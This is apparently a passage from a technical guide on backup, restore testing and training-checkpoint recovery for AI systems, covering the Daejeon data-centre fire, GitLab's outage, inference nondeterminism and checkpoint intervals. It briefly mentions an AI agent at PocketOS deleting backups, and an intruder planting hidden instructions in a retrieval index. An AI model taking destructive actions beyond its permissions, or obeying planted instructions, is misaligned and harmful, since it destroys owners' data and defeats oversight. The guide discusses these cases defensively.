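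Size alone is a poor reason for having no copy. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the first full backup would have taken:

858,000 GB ÷ 1.25 GB per second ≈ 8 days

If the store could deliver data at only a tenth of that speed, the first copy would have taken about 80 days. After that, only changed files would need copying. If 1% of the files changed each day, the daily backup would take 19 hours at the slow speed, which is tight but possible. The speeds and the 1% are assumptions, and the real store may have been slower. Even then, the government could have copied the most important folders first. AI companies can easily accumulate this much data, since 858 TB is about 875 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model.

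Reports differ on how many people lost files. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) gives 750,000 officials. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) gives 191,000 in 74 agencies, and the ministry counted 125,000 actual users. The largest figure probably includes everyone entitled to use G-Drive, and the middle one the staff of the agencies that had adopted it. With 125,000 users, the average loss was about 7 GB each.

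The government's count of affected systems also changed. BEST Magazine reported an initial count of 647, of which the fire destroyed 96 and operators switched off the other 551 as a precaution. Two weeks later the total rose to 709. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* explains that the government could make an exact count only after restoring its own management system, which had also gone down. (That article gives the earlier count as 674, probably by swapping two digits.) An inventory therefore needs a copy outside the systems it lists.

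According to BEST Magazine, G-Drive was the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without any backup. Yet the government needed 95 days to get all 709 systems running again. Only 28 of the original 647 had standby servers elsewhere, and none of those 28 was among the 96 destroyed. Staff told the strategy committee that much of the time went to restoring backups by hand and buying new equipment.

The order of the recovery work made the delay worse. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) describes the state audit board's findings on the recovery. The data centre had set no recovery times for its systems, so it started with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The board put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the centre's lowest estimate.

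In Daejeon, a copy at another site would have saved the files on G-Drive, but only servers at another site could have made the recovery much shorter. Better passwords and delayed deletion would not have helped. In its plan, the strategy committee now asks for off-site backup even for its lowest class of systems, such as websites and internal messaging.

### Three copies, two kinds of storage, one other site

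Administrators have long followed the 3-2-1 rule, which is to keep three copies of the data, counting the original, on two different kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. G-Drive had one copy, while PocketOS had several, but its live database and all the recent backups were on one volume.

The rule dates from a time when the two kinds of storage might be a disk and a tape. In the cloud, it makes more sense to ask whether any one login, company or building could take out all the copies. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how Railway went down for about eight hours in May 2026 after Google Cloud wrongly suspended its account. Railway's databases ran in several of Google's zones, but all under that account. Google restored the account within about ten minutes, but restarting disks, networks and servers took most of the eight hours.

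An offline copy, such as a tape in a safe or an unplugged disk, can't be reached by a misbehaving agent or by someone with a stolen password. But someone has to make it, carry it away and fetch it back, so it is usually old. The Daejeon centre made offline copies at the end of each month, so any system that had to rely on one would have lost almost all of its September data.

An immutable backup stays online, but nobody can change or delete it before a set date. The storage service rejects any request to do so, whoever sends it. Some services also offer a weaker lock that certain administrators can lift, so a thief with one of their passwords can lift it too. The strict lock would have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the backups, whatever permissions its token carried.

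The lock also protects against faulty backup software. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) describes how a problem with a backup program caused files to be lost from the university's supercomputer storage. A backup program needs permission to add new copies, but the lock prevents it from removing old ones.

The lock has to last longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed. If it expires after 14 days, an intruder can tamper with the database, wait two weeks and then delete the clean copies. But a very long lock causes other problems. Ten full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, locked by mistake for a year, cost about $2,350 at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and the company can't delete them early to stop the charges. Locked conversations also can't be deleted when a user asks, unless each user's data is encrypted with a separate key that the company can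 destroy. A lock doesn't protect backups from a fire or from a provider closing the account.

### Where the insurer's copies go

The insurer can keep snapshots and point-in-time recovery next to its live system, because they are the fastest way to undo an ordinary mistake. It should send a second set of backups, locked for 35 days, to a different provider in another city. Four weeks of conversation backups, three versions of the weights, four copies of the index, and the audit logs take up about 750 GB, which costs about $15 a month to store. The insurer can also copy the weights, the configuration and the inventory to an offline disk every few months and keep printed instructions for restoring them with it.

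The live system should be able to add files to the second account, but not delete them. The administrator's password for that account should not be stored anywhere on the live system or its hosting platform. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a hosting platform, and decrypted some customers' stored variables, which often include passwords. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) says up to about 100,000 workspaces were affected, or 1.85% of the total. Any customer who had stored a backup password there had to worry that the intruder could reach the backups too.

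The insurer also needs a recovery key for these copies, stored outside its first provider. Otherwise, it couldn't decrypt them if that provider closed the account and the master key was lost with it.

To meet the four-hour recovery time, the insurer needs two H100s at the second site as well as its files. At $3 an hour each, keeping them ready all month costs about $4,400, nearly 300 times as much as the storage. The insurer could instead rent GPUs only when it needs them, though none may be available, or prepare a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware. If neither option is good enough and the budget won't cover the spare GPUs, the insurer should set a longer recovery time and tell its staff how to look up policies during an outage.

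## How can you tell that a backup will restore?

The insurer now has copies in another city, but nobody has rebuilt the assistant from them. A backup job can copy the wrong folder for months, or encrypt everything with a key that nobody can find. These faults usually stay hidden until someone tries to restore the data.

### How GitLab lost six hours of data

GitLab hosts software projects for other developers. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer meant to empty the data folder of a standby database and emptied the live one instead. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but by then it had removed about 300 GB. GitLab had four possible sources for the missing data:

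- **The standby database.** Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair its replication.
- **A daily export to cloud storage.** The export program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so every export stopped with an error. The system sent emails about the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they weren't properly authenticated. The storage bucket was empty.
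- **The cloud provider's disk snapshots.** Staff had switched these on for the file servers but not for the database servers, because they assumed the other methods were enough.
- **Snapshots made for the staging environment.** These worked. The last scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had made another about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated experiment.

GitLab restored the database from the six-hour-old snapshot. The staging disks were so slow that copying took around 18 hours. The staging process had also removed all webhooks (automatic messages to other programs), which engineers had to recover separately. The lost changes affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for it.

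### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job reports success | The job crashed or never ran | It copied the wrong folder or an empty one |
| The checksum (a hash of the copy) matches | Bytes changed or went missing in transit or storage | The original was already damaged, or nobody has the key |
| One file restores | A key, password or permission doesn't work | Other files are missing or don't fit together |
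| The whole system restores in isolation | Missing parts, incompatible versions, a restore that takes too long | Users can't reach the system, or it can't handle their load |
| Users' traffic moves to the restored system | Wrong addresses, expired certificates, too few GPUs | Problems that arise only in a real disaster, such as a closed cloud account |

GitLab would have failed even the first test, but nobody checked. A monitoring program should therefore send an alert when a success message doesn't arrive, instead of waiting for an error message. It should also check the age and size of the newest backup.

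The fourth test would have shown GitLab both the missing webhooks and the 18-hour copy. Isolation means the restored system can't reach live services or the internet. Without it, a restored program might send customers old emails or run a scheduled job twice. GitLab removed the webhooks from its staging copies for the same reason.

Switching traffic to the restored system is the riskiest test, because users depend on that system during the test. Their new conversations also go into the restored database, so staff have to copy them back to the original afterwards. The insurer could start by switching over a few clerks on a quiet evening.

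### Restoring the assistant

A full test of the insurer's assistant has eight steps:

1. **Obtain the keys.** Staff start with an empty machine that has no access to the live system, since otherwise it might fetch a missing key from there without anyone noticing. They sign in to the backup account, bring together enough holders of the recovery key and unwrap the data keys.
2. **Restore the weights and compare hashes.** At one gigabit per second, 140 GB takes about 19 minutes to download. Staff decrypt the files, compute their hashes and compare them with the ones recorded when the insurer approved the model. That record should be stored separately, because an intruder who could replace both the weights and the hashes would pass the check.
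3. **Match the tokenizer and software versions.** The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens that the model learned. With the wrong tokenizer, correct weights receive the wrong numbers. The inference server, the GPU driver, the numerical precision and the template that wraps each question should also match the recorded versions.
4. **Restore the database.** Staff load a full backup, replay the log of changes and check that the newest conversation is within the five-minute recovery point. They also decrypt a few protected fields and repeat any deletions that users have requested since the backup.
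5. **Check that the vector index fits the embedding model.** Both may use 1,536 numbers per passage and still come from different models. Staff embed 20 stored passages again and compare the results with the stored vectors, which should be almost identical. They then check that a few known questions find the right passages.
6. **Run fixed prompts and compare the answers.** Each prompt includes its policy passages, so that a search fault doesn't look like a fault in the model.
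7. **Confirm access rights.** A clerk's account should be able to read policies but not other people's conversations. An old gateway database can also bring back API keys that the insurer has since cancelled, and accounts of people who have left.
8. **Record the time taken.** The clock runs from the alarm to the first correct answer, and includes the time spent finding key holders and renting GPUs. Staff also note everything they had to fix by hand.

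The restored copy contains real customers' conversations, so it needs the same protection as the live system. Staff should erase it when the test is over.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

The fixed prompts in step 6 are harder to judge than the hashes in step 2, because a perfectly restored model may still word an answer differently. The cause is rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds every result to the nearest number it can store:

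(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

In the second line, the computer rounds 1.0016 down to 1 before it adds 0.0027. A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many requests it processes together.

These differences matter when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the rest of each output followed from a different word even though no randomness was deliberately added.

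Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same weights, prompts and software on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of them. Even on one type of GPU, up to 25% of repeated runs differed because the requests had been grouped differently. On a busy service, the grouping changes constantly with the load. The company Thinking Machines, in an analysis quoted by Willison, identifies this changing load as the main reason identical requests get different answers.

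The test problems were mostly mathematics and science questions with long answers, which have more places to diverge. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of changing. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one change is:

1 − 0.999^L

That is about 5% for an answer of 50 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Prompts with short answers therefore make better tests. Cooper and colleagues also found a difference unrelated to hardware. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so tests on different days gave the model different input. The insurer should use the same date in its test prompts every time.

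### How much difference to accept

Comparing whole answers exaggerates small differences, because one changed word can alter everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens instead. It feeds a finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, whether the copy would have produced the same token after the same preceding text, so an early difference counts only once. If the service picks tokens at random, it and the trusted copy use the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator. More than 98% of tokens matched between acceptable set-ups.

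The insurer can adapt this method by storing approved answers to 50 fixed questions and feeding them through the restored model. With 100 tokens per answer, that makes 5,000 comparisons. It should first run the same comparisons on set-ups it trusts, including each type of GPU it might rent in an emergency, and set the tolerance just beyond the worst result.

Guessing the pass mark would be less reliable than setting it from these trial runs. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly wrong set-ups often still matched on more than 95% of tokens, so a pass mark of 90% would have let them through. They also measured how strongly the trusted model preferred its own token at each mismatch. Rounding mostly changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, while a serious fault produces tokens that the trusted model would hardly ever choose. With this score, 300 tokens were enough to reliably recognise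 a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Recognising a compressed KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. *MemVanta* (2026) reports that large differences from a trusted reference can also point to tokenizer mismatches and compression errors.

The tolerance becomes too loose if the insurer accepts too many set-ups. Karvonen and colleagues' standard score detected a small change in the setting that controls randomness in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B when the trusted copy ran on matching hardware and software. The score no longer detected the change when they pooled results from different GPUs. The insurer could therefore keep a separate tolerance for each type of GPU.

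Doing the calculations in 32 bits removes most of the differences. Cooper and colleagues found that at most 0.51% of problems then gave different text on different GPUs. But 32-bit calculations are slower and differ from those the live service runs, so some test prompts should still use the normal settings.

The insurer may also want to know how many questions the restored model answers correctly, but a small test can mislead. Yuan and colleagues ran one model on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and group size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems and about 1 point on a set of 500. A drop of a few points on 30 questions is therefore no reason to reject a backup.

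An organisation that uses a hosted model cannot hash the model's weights. It can still run fixed prompts, but the provider may have changed the model or its software since the last test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a system fingerprint with each answer to help them track such changes. Customers should save the fingerprint with the approved answers.

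### Twelve tests without a failure

Suppose the insurer restores the whole system once a month, and all twelve tests in a year succeed. If each restore has a probability p of failing, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − p)^12. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^12 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

So even after a year of monthly tests without a failure, the system could still fail more than one restore in five. With 52 successful weekly tests, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 5.6%, and with 365 daily ones it falls to 0.8%. To get the limit below 1% with monthly tests, the insurer would need 299 successes in a row, which would take almost 25 years.

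A script can do most of the eight steps, which makes daily tests affordable. If each test uses two H100s for an hour at $3 per GPU-hour, a month of daily tests costs about $180. The script should use a separate test key, because giving it access to the real recovery key would defeat the purpose of dividing that key among several people.

The calculation assumes that each test is independent and resembles a real emergency, but failures come in runs. After GitLab's version mismatch, every export failed for the same reason, so testing the same export again would have revealed little. Frequent tests are more useful for catching failures early. If a backup job breaks just after a monthly test, the insurer might not notice for 30 days. It locks its copies for only 35 days, so it could have five days left before the last good one expires.

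Daily tests can also miss the same problem every time. A script that always uses the first provider's login service will pass every day until that provider closes the account, and then it will fail. The insurer still needs an occasional test in which people start from the printed instructions and the offline keys.

### How often restores fail

The best data on failed restores come from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money for the key. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks from 2019 to 2022 using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. The study includes 287 victims that had backups:

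| Could the backups restore the data? | Victims | Share that paid the ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 122 (43%) | 11% |
| Partly | 87 (30%) | 28% |
| Not at all | 78 (27%) | 58% |

More than half of these victims could not fully restore their data. The share among all victims may be lower, because an organisation that recovers easily has less reason to call the police or pay for help. The figures are also weak evidence about restores after a disk failure or a fire, when nobody has tried to destroy the backups.

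Of the victims without any backups, 27% paid, a smaller share than among those whose backups were useless. This is perhaps because organisations with valuable data are more likely to make backups. The University of Twente says in a summary of the research that organisations with recoverable backups are 27 times less likely to pay. This appears to be an odds ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors. The difference in the raw figures is much smaller, as 11% of victims with full backups paid, compared with 27% of those with none.

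The follow-up, *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), found that victims with partial or broken backups were no less likely to pay than victims with none, although the earlier analysis had found a small benefit from partial backups. The data did not include the reasons the backups failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest that attackers may have destroyed them, or that they may have been misconfigured, damaged or out of date. They also cite an industry study in which off-site backups failed most often, possibly because they are harder to maintain. The insurer should therefore test its copy in the other city as often as the one beside the live system.

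Surveys by companies that sell security or backup products are larger or newer, but less reliable. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* covers 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom, with some doing both. These figures don't show how many victims tried to restore from backups and failed. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* describes a survey by the backup company Veeam in which nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly, but only 28% of organisations fully restored their data.

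It is less clear how often attackers reach the backups. BetaNews' *Cyber insurance gets more expensive as ransomware attacks target backup storage* reports an older Veeam survey in which 93% of attacks targeted backup storage, though an attempt can fail. In the Dutch data, 165 of the 287 victims with backups could not fully restore from them, whatever the cause, so attackers did lasting damage to the backups in at most 57% of cases. This is still common enough to justify the separate account for the insurer's locked copies.

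### Restoring after a break-in

A backup that restores correctly can also restore an intruder's access. The intruder may have left a hidden account, a scheduled program or an altered setting, and every backup made since then contains it. In the follow-up study, two victims restored their systems without fully cleaning them and were infected again within days. They could recover from their backups again, but the outage lasted longer.

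The insurer first has to estimate when the intruder got in, using logs that the intruder could not change. It should keep copies of the affected disks for the investigators, because the first sign of trouble often comes later than the break-in. If the earliest evidence is 20 days old, staff might choose a backup from 25 days ago to leave some margin. Choosing an older backup increases the amount of recent work they have to recover separately.

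Even a backup made before the break-in contains the weakness that let the intruder in, and passwords that the intruder may have stolen. Staff should therefore build new servers from the software publishers' current versions and restore only data from the backup. They do this on a closed network and install any missing security fixes. Before reconnecting the network, they replace every password, API key and encryption key that the old system could use. If the intruder may have copied a data key, they also re-encrypt the data with a new one.

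Staff can check the weights against the approved hashes. Some older model formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a model without a trusted hash should stay out of the new system. Staff also compare the prompts and configuration with the last reviewed version and check each account. They should rebuild the vector index from the insurer's original policies, because an intruder could have added a document with hidden instructions for the assistant.

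The conversations since the chosen backup are harder to handle. If staff use the assistant every day, 25 days at 20,000 conversations a day comes to 500,000. The insurer can export them from the damaged database as plain text and import them into the new one, without copying accounts, settings or stored programs. It should mark them as unverified, since the intruder may have changed some.

Once the new system passes the eight steps, the insurer can let a few users back in and watch the system's outgoing connections for several days. If the intruder returns, staff can shut the system down and start again from the same locked backup.

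## How does a training run recover from a crash?

The insurer's fine-tuning uses eight GPUs for a day, so if a GPU fails, the insurer can start again and lose at most $576 of GPU time. Companies that train large models from scratch use thousands of GPUs for months. With that much hardware, something breaks every few hours, and each time the run has to resume from a saved state.

### Why one GPU can stop thousands

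Engineers split a large model across a group of GPUs and run many such groups, each holding a full copy and training on different text. At each step, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. No GPU can start the next step without the combined result, so if one stops responding, all the others wait.

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a crash, NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, waits ten minutes by default before it gives up. In ordinary training, every machine then restarts, reconnects to the others and loads the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

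Larger clusters also fail more often. For a cluster of identical parts, *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives the average time between failures as that of one part divided by the number of parts. If a GPU fails once in 80,000 hours, or about nine years, a cluster of 16,000 fails every:

80,000 ÷ 16,000 = 5 hours

Zhao and colleagues start from the same two numbers but report a result of three hours. The difference may come from failures outside the GPUs, judging by Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. That run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Han and colleagues attribute 58.7% of the interruptions to GPUs, or one every 5.3 hours. Other hardware, the network and software caused the rest.

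In Meta's newer figures, a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions. Hardware faults caused 78% of them, most often in the GPUs' memory. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause, but it fell to 7.4% after Meta fixed specific faults and began removing misbehaving GPUs aggressively. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one every 2.6 hours across the whole job. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes at that size, so interruptions increased much faster than the number of GPUs.

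### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint needs several smaller items besides the weights and optimizer state. The table combines the lists that Salpekar and colleagues, *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) give for their systems.

| Part | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training starts from nothing |
| Optimizer state | The next updates have the wrong size, and training can become unstable |
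| Step number and learning-rate schedule | The program makes changes that are too large or too small for this stage of training |
| Position in the training data | The model sees some text twice or never |
| State of the random number generators | Random choices differ from those of an uninterrupted run, so engineers can't reproduce it exactly |
| Layout of the model across the GPUs | The program can't tell which file belongs on which GPU |

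Saving the original random seed isn't enough, because the generators have moved on since the start. The program has to save their current state.

Meta saves the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps, but records its position in the training data after every step because that file is tiny. After a full restart, the program must use the position that matches the weights it has loaded, even if a newer one exists.

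A checkpoint for restarting has to be recent and quick to load, so the program usually stores it near the GPUs and soon replaces it with a newer one. A backup for disasters has to survive a fire or a stolen administrator password, so a team can copy one checkpoint a day to locked storage at another site. The team could then lose up to a day's training in a fire, which is acceptable for such a rare event but far too much for a failure that happens every three hours.

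### How often to save

Suppose training pauses for C seconds at each save, T seconds pass between saves, and the run fails every M seconds on average. The share of time lost is:

C/T + T/(2M)

C/T is the time spent saving. T/(2M) is the work that the run has to repeat, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

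−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0

T = √(2CM)

This is the Young–Daly interval, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly later refined. The derivation here follows Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. With a failure every three hours (10,800 seconds) and a 60-second pause:

T = √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or 19 minutes

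Share lost = 60/1,138 + 1,138/21,600 ≈ 10.5%

Shortening the pause saves far more time than fine-tuning the interval. Cutting the pause from 60 seconds to 5 reduces the time lost from 10.5% to 3%, with a best interval of about 5.5 minutes. With the 60-second pause, saving twice as often or half as often as the formula recommends raises the time lost only from 10.5% to 13.2%.

Training can pause for much less time than the whole save takes. The GPUs copy their state to main memory and resume training while a background program spends several minutes writing it to disk. But the copying can slow down training. Zhao and colleagues found that steps took about seven times as long while a background save was running. A team should measure this slowdown and count the lost time as part of C.

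A ten-minute restart every three hours takes another 5.6% of the time, however often the run saves a checkpoint. When Saxena and colleagues include the restart in their calculation, the best interval between checkpoints in this example grows only from 19 to 20.5 minutes.

With a failure every 18 minutes, ordinary checkpoints barely work. The formula gives a saving interval of 6 minutes if each save pauses training for 60 seconds, and saving and repeated work then take up a third of the time. The formula is inaccurate here because it only holds when pauses and restarts are much shorter than the time between failures. A 10-minute restart, the longest that Salpekar and colleagues measured, leaves at most 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, and some of that goes to repeating lost work.

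### Restarting less of the run

When part of a training run crashes, Meta lets the rest continue. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When they deliberately stopped one group, the other 11 carried on after a short stall. A returning group copies the current state from a healthy one while the others work on the next step. It contributes gradients of zero to that step, and afterwards all 12 copies match again.

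The stalls added up to about 3 minutes per failure. If the repaired group is missing for another 7 minutes, the useful share of the time is:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

This comes from a single full-size experiment. Salpekar and colleagues used 256 GPUs and models with 3 billion active parameters to test whether missing groups harm the model. They saw some fluctuation but no lasting difference.

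FFTrainer, from Tsinghua University, saves so little data that it can do so at every step. The groups already hold identical copies of the weights, so it saves only data that has no other copy, mainly the parts of the optimizer state that the groups divide among themselves. When the training network is idle, FFTrainer sends these parts to the main memory of a neighbouring machine. After a crash, the replacement machine retrieves them and copies the weights from another group.

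Zhao and colleagues tested FFTrainer on 128 RTX 4090 gaming cards, with models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Saving slowed training by less than 3%. With a 13-billion-parameter model, recovery took 29 seconds, compared with 994 for an earlier system called Gemini (unrelated to Google's model). Starting containers and installing software took 813 of Gemini's 994 seconds. A team can avoid most of that time without adopting FFTrainer by keeping a finished container image on every machine.

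If a machine and the neighbour holding its copy fail together, FFTrainer falls back on a full checkpoint. It makes one about every 500 steps, which is every five hours for the 13-billion-parameter model at 36 seconds a step. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the copies in memory would be enough 99.5% of the time over 12 hours on 2,000 servers. However, they assume that servers fail independently, and a power cut in a rack can shut down both neighbours.

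TierCheck, the system by Han and colleagues, saves a full checkpoint every 50 steps to the machine's own memory, a neighbouring machine's memory and remote storage. In between, it saves compressed gradients from each step. To recover, it loads the newest full checkpoint and reapplies the saved gradients. If only the program crashed, the machine's own memory still has everything. If the machine failed, the neighbouring machine has a copy, and if the whole rack lost power, remote storage does.

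The tests used only 16 A800 GPUs. With 20-billion-parameter models, recovery took about 9 seconds after a program crash, 18 after the loss of a machine and 24 to 26 after the loss of a rack. These times cover loading the state and catching up, but not starting the software, so they aren't comparable with FFTrainer's 29 seconds. Saving at every step slowed the training of 40-billion-parameter models by 10.7 to 15.1%. With a failure every three hours, pausing training for 60 seconds every 19 minutes to save in the ordinary way would lose slightly less time. Saving every five steps slowed the 20-billion-parameter models by at most 3.5%.

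TierCheck's compression keeps only about 1% of the gradient values in large tensors, so the restored model differs slightly from the one before the crash. Han and colleagues checked that training still converged, but they did so on a model with 124 million parameters, over 300 times smaller than their largest model.

PHOENIX keeps spare machines ready and swaps one in without ending the job. Like FFTrainer, it copies the optimizer state to another machine's memory at every step. When a machine fails, the others pause, rebuild their connections to include the spare and repeat at most one step. Xie and colleagues tested PHOENIX on up to 512 A100 GPUs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a swap took 17 seconds on 32 GPUs and 30 seconds on 512, mostly to rebuild the connections. Restarting from a checkpoint took 150 seconds on average.

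Saving had no consistent effect on PHOENIX's training speed. But the main test, on 32 to 256 GPUs, used a model with only 2.3 billion parameters. The largest model had 65 billion parameters and ran on 64 GPUs.

Xie and colleagues also report that PHOENIX regained its earlier progress 18.8 times as fast as a run with ordinary checkpoints. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from two simulated failures in 2.4 days, and the paper's step times and counts would give a factor of about 84. The ordinary run also saved only every 5,000 steps, or 2.9 hours, although each save took 8.9 seconds. At that failure rate, the optimal interval between saves under the Young–Daly formula is about 23 minutes, so a well-configured ordinary run would have had much less work to repeat.

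### Checking a saved state

A full checkpoint can consist of thousands of files, or shards, one for each GPU. If the run crashes during a save, some shards may be new and others missing. In TierCheck, each process uploads its shard and then a small completion marker. A coordinator publishes a final marker once it has found all the completion markers, and recovery ignores any checkpoint without the final marker. PHOENIX alternates its saves between two areas of memory, so a crash during a save can damage only the unfinished copy.

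As with any backup, a hash of each shard reveals later damage, but not an error that was already in memory when the program computed the hash.

A checkpoint can still lack something that training needs even when all its shards are present and undamaged. To test for this, the team does a trial resume: it loads the checkpoint on spare GPUs, trains for a few steps on the same text as the original run and compares the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, with the original log. If the optimizer state is missing or the data position is wrong, the gap between the new and logged losses will soon grow. Small differences can come from rounding.

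Some space-saving methods need a wider tolerance for differences in loss after a restart. LayerCheck saves a layer of the model only when it has changed enough since its last save, which made checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller in fine-tuning tests. As a result, the restored layers come from different steps. Sun and colleagues found that the loss after a restart differed by at most 0.54% from that of an uninterrupted run.

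### Errors that nobody notices

A damaged GPU can also produce wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Manufacturing defects and ageing are common causes. Server memory has extra bits that can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but these don't catch a mistake in the calculation itself.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that silent data corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks and Meta's 54-day run six times. In newer data from Meta, silent corruption or invalid numbers caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

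The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. In the 16-bit format BF16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10^38. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Only errors in the exponent noticeably affected the loss. Errors in computing the gradients did the most harm, and in some runs the gradients' overall size rose from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10^19.

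A monitoring program can watch for jumps in the training loss and repeat the last step when it detects one. In the experiments, this effectively limited the damage. But many errors changed the weights without visibly raising the loss, so a normal loss curve doesn't prove that the weights are right. The experiments also didn't cover the spread of errors between GPUs.

*TrainSDC* (2026) describes a newer method for detecting and repairing corrupted values. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended with results close to those of an error-free run. In a test with ten corrupted values, the protection added 1.65% to the training time of a Llama model and 6.76% to that of a Qwen model.

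To find faulty machines, Meta runs the same short training job on individual servers, with settings that make the results exactly repeatable, and compares the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is probably faulty.

### How long to keep old checkpoints

A checkpoint saved after a silent error contains the error, so loading it brings the error back. FFTrainer and PHOENIX keep only the last state or two in memory, so an error that goes unnoticed for an hour will be in all of those copies. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave silent corruption to other tools.

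*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which an error occurs just before a save and the system detects it just afterwards. The newest checkpoint is then useless, but the one before it is good. Two checkpoints are enough if detection never takes longer than the interval between saves. But Meta found some errors only when it evaluated the model.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, estimate the risk when detection takes longer. Suppose a team keeps the last k checkpoints, made T apart, and detection takes D on average, with delays that follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an error is older than every checkpoint is at most:

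e^(−(k − 1)T/D)

The stored checkpoints cover a period of (k − 1)T. If detection takes a day on average, checkpoints covering one day leave a risk of up to 37%, and checkpoints covering a week reduce it to 0.1%. If detection takes two days on average, checkpoints covering a week still leave a risk of up to 3%.

Keeping every 19-minute checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model for a week would take about 520 TB. A team can instead keep the latest three checkpoints, one from every six hours of the past week, and one from each week of training, which it keeps until the finished model has passed its evaluation. This takes about 30 TB, plus 1 TB for each week of training, and costs a little over $600 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. But the team may have to repeat up to six more hours of training after a silent error. If it evaluates the model only once a week, it should keep the six-hourly checkpoints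 for at least two weeks, to leave time for an investigation.

Slow error detection is no reason to save checkpoints less often. Saxena and colleagues recommend an interval longer than the detection delay, but their formula leaves out the time lost to any delay shorter than the interval. Aupy and colleagues show that the delay adds the same amount of lost time per error whatever the interval, as long as the team still has a checkpoint from before the error.

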